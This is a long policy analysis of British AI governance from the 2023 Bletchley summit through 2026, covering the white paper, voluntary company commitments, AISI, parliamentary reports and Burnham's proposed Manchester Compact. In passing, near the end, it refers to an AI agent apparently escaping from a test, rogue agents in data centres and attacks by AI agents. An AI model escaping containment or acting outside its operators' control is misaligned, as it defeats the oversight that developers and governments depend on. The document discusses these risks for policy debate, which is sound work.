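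The report was also easier for governments to support, because nominating one expert takes almost no effort and the findings oblige nobody to act. A summit that kept to Bletchley's subject would eventually have had to discuss the eight policies, including making the companies' promises legally binding, on which governments had real differences. Better rules for the summit series could have secured time for the scientific report and for a review of the Seoul commitments, but they could not have made governments agree on regulation.

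The report's secretariat is funded from AISI's budget, which makes the report independent of the summit hosts but dependent on Britain. A future government looking to cut that budget could easily cut the secretariat, and no other country has promised to take over from Britain.

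## Promoting safety abroad without an AI law at home, 2023 to 2024

When Sunak invited other governments to Bletchley, Britain had no general law on AI and no plan to pass one soon. Donelan had set out this policy on 29 March 2023, ten weeks before Sunak announced the summit, in the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. She wrote that "a heavy-handed and rigid approach can stifle innovation" and that the government did not intend to legislate at first. Ministers had the EU in mind, and the law firm Freshfields, in *UK staying the course on pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, read the white paper as dismissing a wide-ranging act like the EU's.

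### The white paper

The government asked existing regulators to apply five principles:

- **Safety, security and robustness:** AI systems should work reliably, and organisations should keep checking their risks.
- **Transparency and explainability:** people should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and how it reaches decisions, in as much detail as the risk justifies.
- **Fairness:** AI should not discriminate unfairly or undermine anyone's legal rights.
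- **Accountability and governance:** it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its life.
- **Contestability and redress:** people should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

The regulators would apply these principles through the laws they already enforced. Ministers wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology, because the same chatbot can be harmless on a clothing retailer's website but dangerous in a hospital. This also spared them from writing a legal definition of AI that might soon be out of date. They rejected a new AI regulator, which they thought would cause "complexity and confusion", and planned a central government team to track risks and look for gaps in regulation.

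The government expected to require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles when Parliament had time to legislate, unless experience showed that this was unnecessary. The duty would have applied to regulators, not companies. Some regulators had already told the government that they lacked the legal basis to consider the principles at all, and officials had found that many were short of technical expertise.

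### A biased hiring tool

The government used recruitment as an example in the white paper and again in its consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). In the second version, a fictional accountancy firm buys a tool that shortlists job applicants from their forms. A British company built the tool on a foreign developer's foundation model, which was trained on biased employment records. The firm turns down a well-qualified applicant, Ms Smith, who claims discrimination.

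British law already gave several people and bodies something to do in such a case.

| Who could act | Law | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Ms Smith, at an employment tribunal | Equality Act 2010 | The accountancy firm |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Equality Act 2010 | The accountancy firm |
| Information Commissioner's Office | Data protection law, which requires fair use of personal data and limits fully automated decisions | The firm, and any other company that decides how to use the data |
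| Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate | Employment agency law | A recruitment agency, if one used the tool |

Ms Smith could win if the tool put people of her sex or race, for example, at a disadvantage that the firm could not justify. But she would first have to discover that a tool had rejected her. The UK government had said its approach would create no new rights or routes to redress, so the principles would help her only indirectly, through any guidance the regulators wrote together.

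The law becomes weaker further up the supply chain, and equality law rarely applies to anyone but the employer. The company that built the tool might be liable if it had acted as the employer's agent, or if its contract required it to follow equality law. The foreign developer is best placed to correct the model but is the hardest to reach under British law, and some British laws apply only to companies based in Britain. The UK government accepted that this could lead to harm and discourage firms from adopting AI, which its pro-innovation policy was supposed to encourage.

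A data protection bill before Parliament would have relaxed one of the rules in the table by giving organisations more grounds for making important decisions by computer alone. People could still have asked for a human to intervene.

### Why general-purpose models had no regulator

Regulators can work out who is responsible for a hiring tool because its use is obvious, but a general-purpose model may have thousands of uses. The medicines regulator can act if a company sells a product built on the model as a medical device, and the financial regulator can act if a bank uses it to assess loans. The UK government gave the example of one biased model that supports both healthcare and recruitment. Each regulator could deal with the harm in its own field, but neither would be responsible for the model that caused it.

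The gap was wider for the dangers on the Bletchley agenda. No British regulator was responsible for checking, before a model's release, whether it could help someone plan a biological attack or might escape its operators' control. AISI was taking on that work, but it could not compel companies to cooperate.

Ministers acknowledged from the start, in the white paper, that large language models such as those behind ChatGPT were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, but they said it would be "premature" to act. In 2024 they went further and said that developers of highly capable general-purpose systems, the kind of AI the summit had been about, faced the least clear legal responsibilities while presenting some of the greatest potential risks.

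The regulators that the domestic policy depended on were not at Bletchley either, according to the London technology lawyers Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown in *The UK’s AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*. A forum of four of these regulators took part in a fringe event instead.

### From the speech to the election

Sunak, who had called his refusal to rush into regulation "a point of principle" in his October speech, told reporters afterwards that encouraging innovation had "historically" served Britain well, according to City A.M.'s *Rishi Sunak*. On the summit's last day he rejected the idea that companies should have to prove their systems safe, Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown reported. He said the companies had a moral responsibility, but that testing was mainly the government's job. Yet that same day his government listed eight policies for later summits, including a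 presumption that some models are dangerous until their developers prove otherwise.

Five days later, on 7 November, King Charles read out the government's plans for new laws in the King's Speech, which did not include an AI bill. The House of Commons science committee had asked for one in August, warning that the EU's rules might otherwise become the standard everyone followed.

The government had received more than 400 responses to the white paper and had delayed its reply to take account of the summit, according to its *Policy Updates* (2023). It promised a reply by the end of the year and published it on 6 February 2024. Ministers kept the non-statutory approach and still did not introduce the "due regard" duty. They asked 14 regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April, and offered regulators £10 million to improve their skills, a tenth of the Taskforce's initial funding.

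Sanchez-Graells, in *High hopes but little movement for public sector AI use regulation*, found very little change from the original proposals and a regulatory system still "under construction". This was a fair description of the rules for hiring tools and most other uses of AI, but ministers had changed their position on the most advanced models. They now wrote that every country would eventually need some binding rules, and that Britain's approach might "leave the developers of those systems unaccountable". They suggested rules for a small number of developers, with thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model and on tests of its capabilities.

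Before legislating, ministers wanted to be satisfied on several points:

- Voluntary measures would not work with all the companies concerned.
- Existing legal powers could not deal with the risk.
- New rules would reduce the risk significantly without unduly harming innovation or competition.

The government set no date for deciding whether to legislate, and promised only an update by the end of 2024. Within three months, the first condition for legislating had arguably been met, because most laboratories had reportedly not given AISI early access to their models. A voluntary approach had already failed on copyright, where AI developers and copyright holders could not agree on a code of practice.

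Individual members of Parliament tried to legislate sooner. In May 2023 the Labour MP Mick Whitley proposed a bill on AI at work and workers' rights. In November the Conservative peer Lord Holmes introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which would have written the five principles into law, created an AI authority to coordinate regulators and find gaps in their powers, and required businesses that used AI to appoint a responsible officer. Such bills seldom become law without the government's support. Holmes's bill passed the Lords in May 2024 but fell, along with the data protection bill, when Sunak called an election on 22 May, during the Seoul summit. Labour, which had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, won on 4 July.

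### Washington and Brussels

In the same months, the United States and the EU placed legal duties on the developers Britain was asking to cooperate voluntarily. Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used a Cold War law on defence production to make companies report the training of very large models and the results of their safety tests, but it did not require them to get permission before releasing a model. The EU agreed the content of its AI Act in December and gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened.

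| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced models, mid-2024 | Voluntary commitments | Developers must report training and test results above 10²⁶ computing operations | Stricter duties, normally above 10²⁵ operations, to test models, reduce serious risks and report incidents; in force from August 2025 |
| AI hiring tools | Equality and data protection law | Discrimination law and new guidance for federal contractors | Existing law, plus later duties on both the makers and the users of the tools |

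The American rules were in an executive order, which was quick to issue but easy to revoke. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The EU's rules were harder to undo, but by mid-2024 they had not yet constrained any developer of an advanced model.

### Whether light regulation helped Britain as host

The history of the AI Act gives some support to Sunak's argument that understanding should come before law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators had to add them later. A British law drafted at the same time might well have had the same gap.

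But the argument does not apply equally to all AI. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the claim that nobody understood AI "overly bleak" in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), because researchers had studied its social and ethical risks for years. Biased hiring tools were one of the better-known problems, and the government's white paper referred to an existing technical standard for reducing bias. Even for frontier models, a lack of understanding is a reason to demand information. Ministers had raised the possibility of compulsory reporting for large models in the white paper, seven months before Biden ordered it. They could have legislated for reporting without deciding how dangerous the models were.

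Supporters could also argue that light rules made Britain an acceptable host to the Americans and the companies. The approach may have made the companies more comfortable, but the record does not show that Britain needed it to bring them to Bletchley. Donelan wrote in the 2024 response that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had all supported the British approach, and Computer Weekly reported that the technology industry welcomed it, but the companies had an obvious interest in praising a policy that required nothing new of them. They also came to Bletchley in the same week that Biden imposed his reporting rules, and joined the testing statement alongside the EU, which was about to regulate them.

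Wider business opinion was more mixed. The CBI (2023), Britain's main business lobby, welcomed Sunak's refusal to rush but asked for "immediate effective governance" at home. ITPro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* reported that firms wanted more clarity and oversight. Gill and Shepley (2023) of the Institute for Government argued in *Government* that ministers should also prioritise preparing Britain itself for AI.

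Critics could accuse Britain of asking others for accountability that it did not require itself. The government's admission in February 2024 that its approach might leave developers unaccountable is strong evidence for this, especially since it had known about the gap before it announced the summit. The charge of hypocrisy is weaker, because Britain did not ask other countries to pass laws, and the Declaration allowed each to choose its own policies. Britain's policy was weak, but it was consistent, since it asked companies for voluntary undertakings both at home and abroad.

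The critics' other claim, that Britain lost influence over rules made elsewhere, is only partly right. Gill predicted soon after the summit that voluntary arrangements could quickly become legal requirements in the United States and Europe, and that a flexible British alternative would carry less weight outside the EU. The EU had its law by mid-2024. But after Brexit Britain had no seat in the negotiations, and a British act in 2024 would have come too late to change the EU's rules. A British law might have given other countries a different model to copy, the opportunity the science committee feared Britain would miss, but it would not have helped the British company in the government's example, which would still have to follow EU rules to sell its hiring tool in Germany.

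## What Labour governments did with the summit's legacy, 2024 to 2026

Keir Starmer's Labour government took office eight months after Bletchley. It inherited a small AISI, one interim edition of the scientific report, the companies' new Seoul commitments and an upcoming summit in France. Domestic AI policy rested on five principles without legal force, and Labour had promised to add binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models.

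### The promised AI bill

Peter Kyle, Starmer's first technology secretary, described the law in remarks quoted in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. He said that voluntary codes governed frontier AI and that Labour "would put it on a statutory footing" and make the laboratories release their safety data. He also said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. Governments at Bletchley had put off eight policies, including a legal footing for voluntary commitments. By July 2024 the companies had made specific promises in Seoul, so a short law could have required them to keep those promises.

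The King's Speech that month was more cautious. The government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, which did not commit ministers to introducing a bill. According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, talk of a draft bill by the end of 2024 came to nothing, as did a consultation that ministers had trailed in late 2025.

Part of the delay came from making the bill bigger, because a narrow law for a few developers now had to wait for much harder questions to be settled. *Fake bridge, real consequences*, by the consultancy SEC Newgate, reports that ministers put off regulation in favour of a "comprehensive" bill that might not appear until mid-2026. Computer Weekly listed four subjects on which the government thought it needed new laws: frontier AI, copyright, chatbots, and an "AI Growth Lab" for trying out products under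 relaxed rules. Copyright had already dominated the final exchanges between the Commons and the Lords over a data bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

The government's priorities had also shifted towards growth. In January 2025 Starmer launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Its architect was Matt Clifford, who had prepared the Bletchley summit for Sunak, and the government accepted its 50 recommendations, according to Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025). Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, argued in the New Statesman's *Does the UK need an AI Act?* (2025) that the plan supported the AI industry but did too little about the social and economic upheaval ahead. She accused the government of treating regulation as the opposite of innovation. The plan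 did not have to contain safety rules, since ministers had promised those in a separate bill, but without that bill it was most of Labour's AI policy.

A year later, Starmer said in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) that he had launched the plan because AI was "progressing at extraordinary speed". Sunak had given much the same reason for holding the safety summit.

In December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians asked Starmer for binding rules on the most powerful systems. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported that the campaign group ControlAI had organised the appeal and that former Labour defence secretary Des Browne and former Conservative environment minister Zac Goldsmith were among its leaders. Lord Camrose, Sunak's AI minister during the summit, now wanted binding global rules, with "tripwires" that would trigger tests and require off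 switches. DSIT replied that existing regulators already covered AI. They did cover hiring tools and medical devices, but the previous government had conceded in February 2024 that they did not cover general-purpose models.

Starmer resigned on 22 June 2026. In almost two years his government had not introduced the law, and the companies' undertakings were still voluntary.

### The Paris refusal and AISI's new name

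In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the closing statement of the Paris summit. Days later, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

Campos and Touzet reported for RUSI that the government's stated objections to the Paris text were its lack of practical clarity about global governance and concerns about national safety. They suggested that the refusal could be read as a defence of Bletchley's legacy, because Britain was still funding AISI and other safety research. They also thought Britain might be trying to turn its safety expertise into a commercial advantage. The first reading is a plausible explanation of the refusal to endorse the text. The organisers had pushed the safety report to the margins of the Paris summit, and a government that cared about frontier risks had little reason to endorse the result.

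Rachovitsa saw the refusal and the renaming together as a turn towards Washington. She noted that AISI had also changed its public language, replacing "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and dropping references to unequal outcomes and public accountability. Kyle had questioned whether the institute's staff should study bias or freedom of expression, and the Trump administration was hostile to existing research on both. The Americans renamed their own institute in June 2025, four months after Britain, so Britain was not copying the American name, though it may have been anticipating what Washington wanted.

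According to Improve the News' *UK*, defenders of the new name called it a logical evolution because security had always been central to the institute's work. They had a point. The institute went on testing whether models could help with cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and in 2026 it published work on whether people would be able to oversee more capable systems. This work covered the two dangers, misuse and loss of control, that Britain had chosen for Bletchley. The renaming mainly removed bias and other social harms from the institute's work. Sunak's government had promised in 2023 that the institute would examine these harms, partly in answer to the summit's critics. Rachovitsa's claim that the institute now deals only with threats from outsiders is therefore overstated, but the critics lost one of the few concessions they had won.

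In February 2026 Britain signed the closing declaration of the New Delhi summit, which committed governments to little on frontier risks. If lack of substance had been Britain's main objection in Paris, it should have objected again. The obvious difference is that the United States signed this time. That supports Rachovitsa's reading, although Britain may also have been reluctant to offend India.

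Closeness to Washington brought Britain less than ministers had hoped. During Trump's state visit the two governments signed a Tech Prosperity Deal and advertised £150 billion of future investment in Britain. By July 2026 the deal was reportedly on hold and the White House had temporarily limited foreign access to new American models (Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026)). Starmer's government had begun to look for other partners by then. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, said in April that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). She said that AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos had made many other countries want to learn from the institute.

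### Burnham and the end of DSIT

Andy Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT in his first week. The department had organised the summit, founded AISI and written both governments' AI policies. Baroness Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, said that technology and innovation were "not separate sectors of our economy", and that the government wanted every department to deal with them. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) found expert opinion divided. Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, criticised DSIT for low morale, constant restructuring, slow progress and too much deference to American technology companies. Others worried about how the new arrangement would work.

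The business department took over science and innovation, while AISI and much of AI policy moved to the centre of government. Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister for AI, gained the right to attend Cabinet but did not become a full member.

Burnham did not make these changes out of any great interest in AI. He later admitted that others had to persuade him to put an AI minister at the Cabinet table, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. A week into the job, he asked in a video whether AI could build a train, and people in the technology industry replied that it could.

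His advisers had better reasons to take AI seriously. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, for the Carnegie Endowment, that AISI anchored Britain's influence abroad and had been the only body outside America with early access to Mythos. On 3 August Narayan told Reuters (*Britain says it is open to AI regulation*) that such access was "really, really unique" and that he would consider regulation if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public.

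### The pressure for a law

Within weeks, Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, and the White House had asked American companies to hold back new models. The voluntary system had fallen short of Narayan's description, but ministers did not introduce a bill in response. The summer's attacks by AI agents strengthened the case for legislation, as did public warnings from Anthropic researchers that AI could kill everyone.

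In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let ministers order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous AI system. The government rejected it. A spokesperson told LBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop their misuse elsewhere (*UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026). This is a good argument against relying on such a power, but the power would still matter if rogue agents were running in British data centres.

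At the Labour conference Narayan went further and suggested that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. He said Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model in the country. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that Narayan was overstating the law, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the copyright owners but does not face a ban. Even a ban on training in Britain would not cover models that companies train in California and sell to British customers.

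Some Labour MPs also wanted the government to do more. In September one of them, Alex Sobel, introduced a bill without government support to prohibit superintelligence and restrict the resources needed to build it. ControlAI had drafted the bill. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quoted its definition of superintelligence, which covers any AI that can seriously damage British security by its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" the authorities or make them ineffective. This definition avoids a technical threshold that would soon be out of date, but officials could find it hard to apply before a system had done the damage.

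#### Two parliamentary reports

Sobel also chaired the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose MPs and peers had spent over a year on *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), published on 14 September. The report dealt largely with the harms that Britain had kept off the Bletchley agenda: sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling that falls hardest on Black and minority ethnic prisoners, facial recognition without consent, and software that picks out workers for discipline without good reason. The committee found that powerful developers could pass liability to the organisations using their systems, which were often less able to prevent harm, the same problem that the white paper's fictional job applicant, Ms Smith, had faced.

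The committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses and stricter duties for riskier systems.

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which focused on frontier models. The committee's MPs, who came from three parties, wrote that the most capable models were advancing "faster than our ability to manage the risks" and identified ten gaps in British safeguards. The table lists each gap beside the closest thing governments or companies had offered in 2023 or 2024.

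| Gap in British safeguards | Nearest voluntary counterpart |
|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harm or risk | Each company sets its own thresholds (Seoul) |
| No statutory power to obtain models | Companies agree in general terms to government testing (Bletchley) |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Companies consider outside evaluators' results "as appropriate" (Seoul) |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Companies assess risks during training, where appropriate (Seoul) |
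| No safety evidence required before release | Companies assess risks before release and publish a framework (Seoul) |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Official guidance suggests sharing information with governments (October 2023) |
| No power to halt a release | Companies promise to stop if they cannot keep risks below their thresholds (Seoul) |
| Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Governments leave open-source models to a later summit (Bletchley) |
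| Inadequate liability and redress | None |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | None |

For the first seven gaps, the MPs mostly wanted to give legal force to things that companies had promised or officials had recommended, so their proposals are less radical than they look. The exception is that the MPs want ministers to set the limits, on evidence from AISI, and a separate regulator to enforce them, whereas at Seoul each company chose its own.

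The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament, according to SCL. It also wanted the government to explain how five approaches would fit together: targeted regulation of known risks, a duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The MPs acknowledged that American and Chinese firms beyond Britain's jurisdiction make the majority of the most advanced models. Unlike the government, they did not conclude that action at home can achieve little. They said that talks abroad must not delay a British law.

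#### What ministers offered instead

Narayan had set out the government's position in a speech on 12 October, between the two reports. He said ministers would "legislate wherever necessary" but would also rely on scientists and institutions, because openly released models made it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island". The measures that accompanied the speech dealt more with national defences than with AI developers. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that two trials had used frontier AI to find and fix over 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems, and that the government would extend the trials. Officials were also planning how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies they normally prepare for.

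The closest thing to regulation was a promise to explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it, including how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. The bill requires essential services such as hospitals and energy suppliers, and the data centres and IT firms that support them, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These reports would help officials after an AI system had attacked a hospital, but a hospital could not report that an agent had escaped from a test, which only the developer could have known in July 2026.

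### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's main initiative was a promise, made at the United Nations on 22 September, to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reported that he cited the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups drew up principles for each country to put into effect. He wanted global principles and standards that would give governments the transparency and access they needed. The same day he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States, according to The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*.

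Kendall told Politico that, before Burnham took office, ministers had already discussed making AI the theme of the G20 presidency. In late November a cyber-attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, to take services offline. One person familiar with events told Politico that this was when Burnham decided the matter had become serious.

On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* listed its four guardrails:

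1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public are informed.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

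The first guardrail reflected the warning in AISI's letter to him. The institute's directors wrote that AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They also said that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

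Burnham also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair. He had spread DSIT's work across several departments four months earlier, and he evidently thought that ministers needed to coordinate on AI under his leadership. The government presented the committee as a way to pursue AI's benefits as well as its safety, so it may face the conflict that made Starmer's ministers hesitate over a bill.

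Burnham and his team were still drafting the four guardrails over the weekend before he appeared on the Monday, according to one of Politico's sources. Clement-Jones, who chairs the parliamentary group on AI, thought the guardrails needed much more work. A Labour MP called the approach a mess and doubted that Beijing or Washington knew what Britain wanted. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, gave Burnham some credit for changing his mind but thought the delay reflected badly on him.

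A rushed start does not determine the quality of a summit's final text. Sunak announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023 without an agenda, and British officials had objectives by September. Burnham has a year to prepare for the summit due on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

#### What Burnham asks for, and of whom

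| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Manchester Compact, as proposed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would agree | 28 countries and the EU | The G20, including the United States, China and Russia |
| Asked of governments | To identify shared risks, develop their own policies and keep meeting | To accept that people must always control AI, and to back common standards |
| Asked of companies | To publish safety policies and cooperate with testing | To disclose risks, report incidents quickly and accept independent checks |
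| Means | Voluntary undertakings, a scientific report and a new British institute | AISI's expertise, offered to companies and other countries, and technical standards still to be written |
| Enforcement | None | None proposed so far |

Burnham is asking for more than Sunak did. The Bletchley Declaration was vague about loss of control, while Burnham wants governments to state that people must always be able to step in. Incident reporting is also new as a central demand. The companies accepted a version of independent checks in 2023, but Burnham wants outsiders to be able to examine how developers manage risk, which is broader than testing a finished model.

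Britain is better equipped than it was in 2023, because AISI has tested dozens of models and other institutes use its software. Burnham has offered AISI's help to other countries, and the institute was due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. Standards could make the guardrails concrete. For instance, a requirement that people can "step in" means little until somebody specifies how fast an operator must be able to stop an agent and how to test that. Andrew Strait, who led AISI's work on societal resilience until August, told Politico that complete standards would take years.

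Some officials envisage a compact in two stages. In the first, governments would agree on standards, many of them already under discussion, that companies could largely police themselves. The second would be a formal global agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. If only the first stage succeeds, the compact will be a more detailed version of the Seoul commitments, with the G20's endorsement.

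Burnham's position at home is more awkward than Sunak's was. If he asks G20 governments to ensure that developers report incidents and submit to outside checks, their negotiators can point out that British law requires neither. The MPs included both omissions in their list of ten gaps, twelve days before he announced the guardrails. A British bill would at least show other governments the rules he has in mind.

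#### With or without Washington and Beijing

Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, a post that AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasted with Burnham's warnings. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), published in December, argued that Britain could use its presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but would need the support of America and China. Those two governments hold their own talks on AI, so neither needs Manchester to speak to the other. Britain would have to offer something those talks cannot, such as tests that both sides trust or a text that also binds other countries.

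The alternative is to begin with countries that are already willing. One person close to the discussions described the plan to Politico as almost a coalition of the willing, and another said an agreement would be a huge victory for middle powers. Twenty such countries and the EU had issued a joint statement in October calling for measures to control frontier models. Norway and Finland led the statement, and Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were among those that signed. Britain did not sign. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called Britain's absence noticeable but said the country could still strengthen its position by coordinating this group and taking the lead on AI security.

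Britain had also relied on an inner group at Bletchley, but that group included the United States, where most of the important AI companies are based. A coalition without the United States would contain few frontier developers. Its members could still set common conditions for selling AI in their markets, which would affect American firms more than another declaration of principles. But they would risk a quarrel with the US administration, on which several of them depend for defence and for access to AI models. Britain may have stayed out of the October statement for this reason, though ministers have not publicly explained its absence.

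Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait until November 2027, but Politico's sources expected no separate session on AI in Miami, where they thought the war in Ukraine would dominate. Jonathan Black, who negotiated the Bletchley Declaration with Clifford and was once Britain's G20 sherpa, expected at most something very high-level there, such as a speech by Burnham. He said that sherpas usually settle the outline of a summit agreement at their first meetings, in December or January and then in March. The business committee has asked ministers to publish their G20 objectives, with negotiating priorities and named ministers, within three months of its report, which would be by mid-February, in time for the March meeting.

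## What hosting cost Britain and what it gained

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology spent £27.7 million on the summit in the 2023–24 financial year, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. That is roughly £185,000 for each of the about 150 representatives who came.

DSIT did not break the sum down, and it counted only its own spending. *Police to provide constant presence as world leaders head to Milton Keynes*, from the local radio station MKFM, describes a "comprehensive security operation" by Thames Valley Police around Bletchley Park, with fencing and barriers on nearby footpaths. DSIT did not say whether it had reimbursed the police or any other public body. The £27.7 million is therefore a reliable figure for DSIT's own spending and probably a minimum for the total cost to taxpayers.

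Two contracts on the government's procurement site are examples of what ministers paid for, though it is unclear whether the £27.7 million includes them. One was a £21,000 consultancy contract for a testing exercise involving several agencies (Contracts Finder, 2024). The government awarded the other, worth £487,325, without a competition to the British AI company Faculty for safety research (Contracts Finder, 2023). It ran from 5 September to 3 November, the day after the summit closed.

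The work that followed cost much more than the event. Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official who appeared with Clifford before the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, said the Taskforce and its successor had £100 million across 2023–24 and 2024–25, or about £50 million a year. The two days at Bletchley cost more than half of that annual sum, and as much as about five months of AISI's later annual budget of some £66 million. They cost nearly three times the £10 million that ministers offered regulators in February 2024 to improve their AI skills.

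Around the summit, the UK government also raised its investment in public computing for AI research from £100 million to £300 million. It planned to link Isambard-AI in Bristol to Dawn, a new machine in Cambridge, which would give researchers more than 30 times the capacity of Britain's largest existing public system. Britain has also paid for the scientific report. In April 2025, DSIT announced in *International Resource* (2025) that it needed an outside organisation to find, employ and pay the specialists who would help deliver the next edition.

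Hosting the summit took a "massive amount" of both Sunak's and Donelan's time, according to Mian. A government witness later told a UK parliamentary committee that so much effort had gone into the summit and the institute that a lot of what officials said had "necessarily" been about safety. The witness wished they could talk "with equal emphasis about safety and innovation". The focus on safety was a drawback by Sunak's own standard, because he had wanted the summit to attract investors.

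### What would have happened without a summit

Ciaran Martin, the former cyber security chief, argued in a piece for the Blavatnik School of Government that without Bletchley, AI would have gone on developing without debate. Britain had not bid for the summit as cities bid for the Olympics, and he wrote that a better one would not have taken its place.

He was probably right that nobody else was about to hold such a meeting, but governments were already acting on AI in other ways. *Global AI summit prompts flurry of activity on AI safety* (2023), by the London law firm Linklaters, noted that in the same week the United Nations announced an advisory body on AI, the G7 published guiding principles and Biden signed his executive order. The firm credited the summit with creating momentum, but the G7 had begun its work months earlier and for its own reasons.

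A fairer comparison is with a Britain that set up the Taskforce and took part in the G7's work but held no summit. It would still have had the Taskforce, with Hogarth as chair and £100 million in funding, as well as London offices for OpenAI and Anthropic and a promise of early access from three leading laboratories. Sunak's government had all of these, or firm plans for them, by the end of June 2023, before it named a venue, so only gains beyond them can be attributed to the summit.

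### Investment

Hosting could have attracted investment by bringing company heads together with ministers, or by giving Britain a reputation as a safe place to develop and use AI. Clifford relied on the second idea when he told MPs that only safe AI would be adopted. But when an MP asked him how to help smaller companies grow, he said a healthy industry needs talent, capital, computing power and data. A summit supplies none of these directly, although ministers used this one to announce more computing power.

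OpenAI and Anthropic had both chosen London for offices by the end of June 2023, four months before the summit. Sunak had announced the summit only on 7 June, so it is unlikely to have mattered much to either company. Their decisions may instead have helped the summit by making London a more credible host. Bloomberg noted that DeepMind and the chip designer Arm, both founded in Britain, had looked to American investors to fund their global ambitions. A foreign laboratory's office brings jobs, but it does not solve the problem of British companies relying on American money to expand.

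Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda with the British government in 2025, and Google DeepMind reached an agreement with it that December. The same three companies had promised the Taskforce access to their models in June 2023. The summit may have strengthened these relationships, and it helped to make AISI permanent, which gave the companies a lasting partner in government. But the parts of the memoranda about public services and investment fit Labour's growth policy better than the Bletchley agenda, and Starmer's government would probably have sought them without the summit.

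The United States seems unlikely to have signed the 2025 Tech Prosperity Deal with Britain as a reward for Bletchley. By then, Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI, and Vance had told the Paris summit that he had not come to discuss safety. The deal was also reportedly on hold by July 2026.

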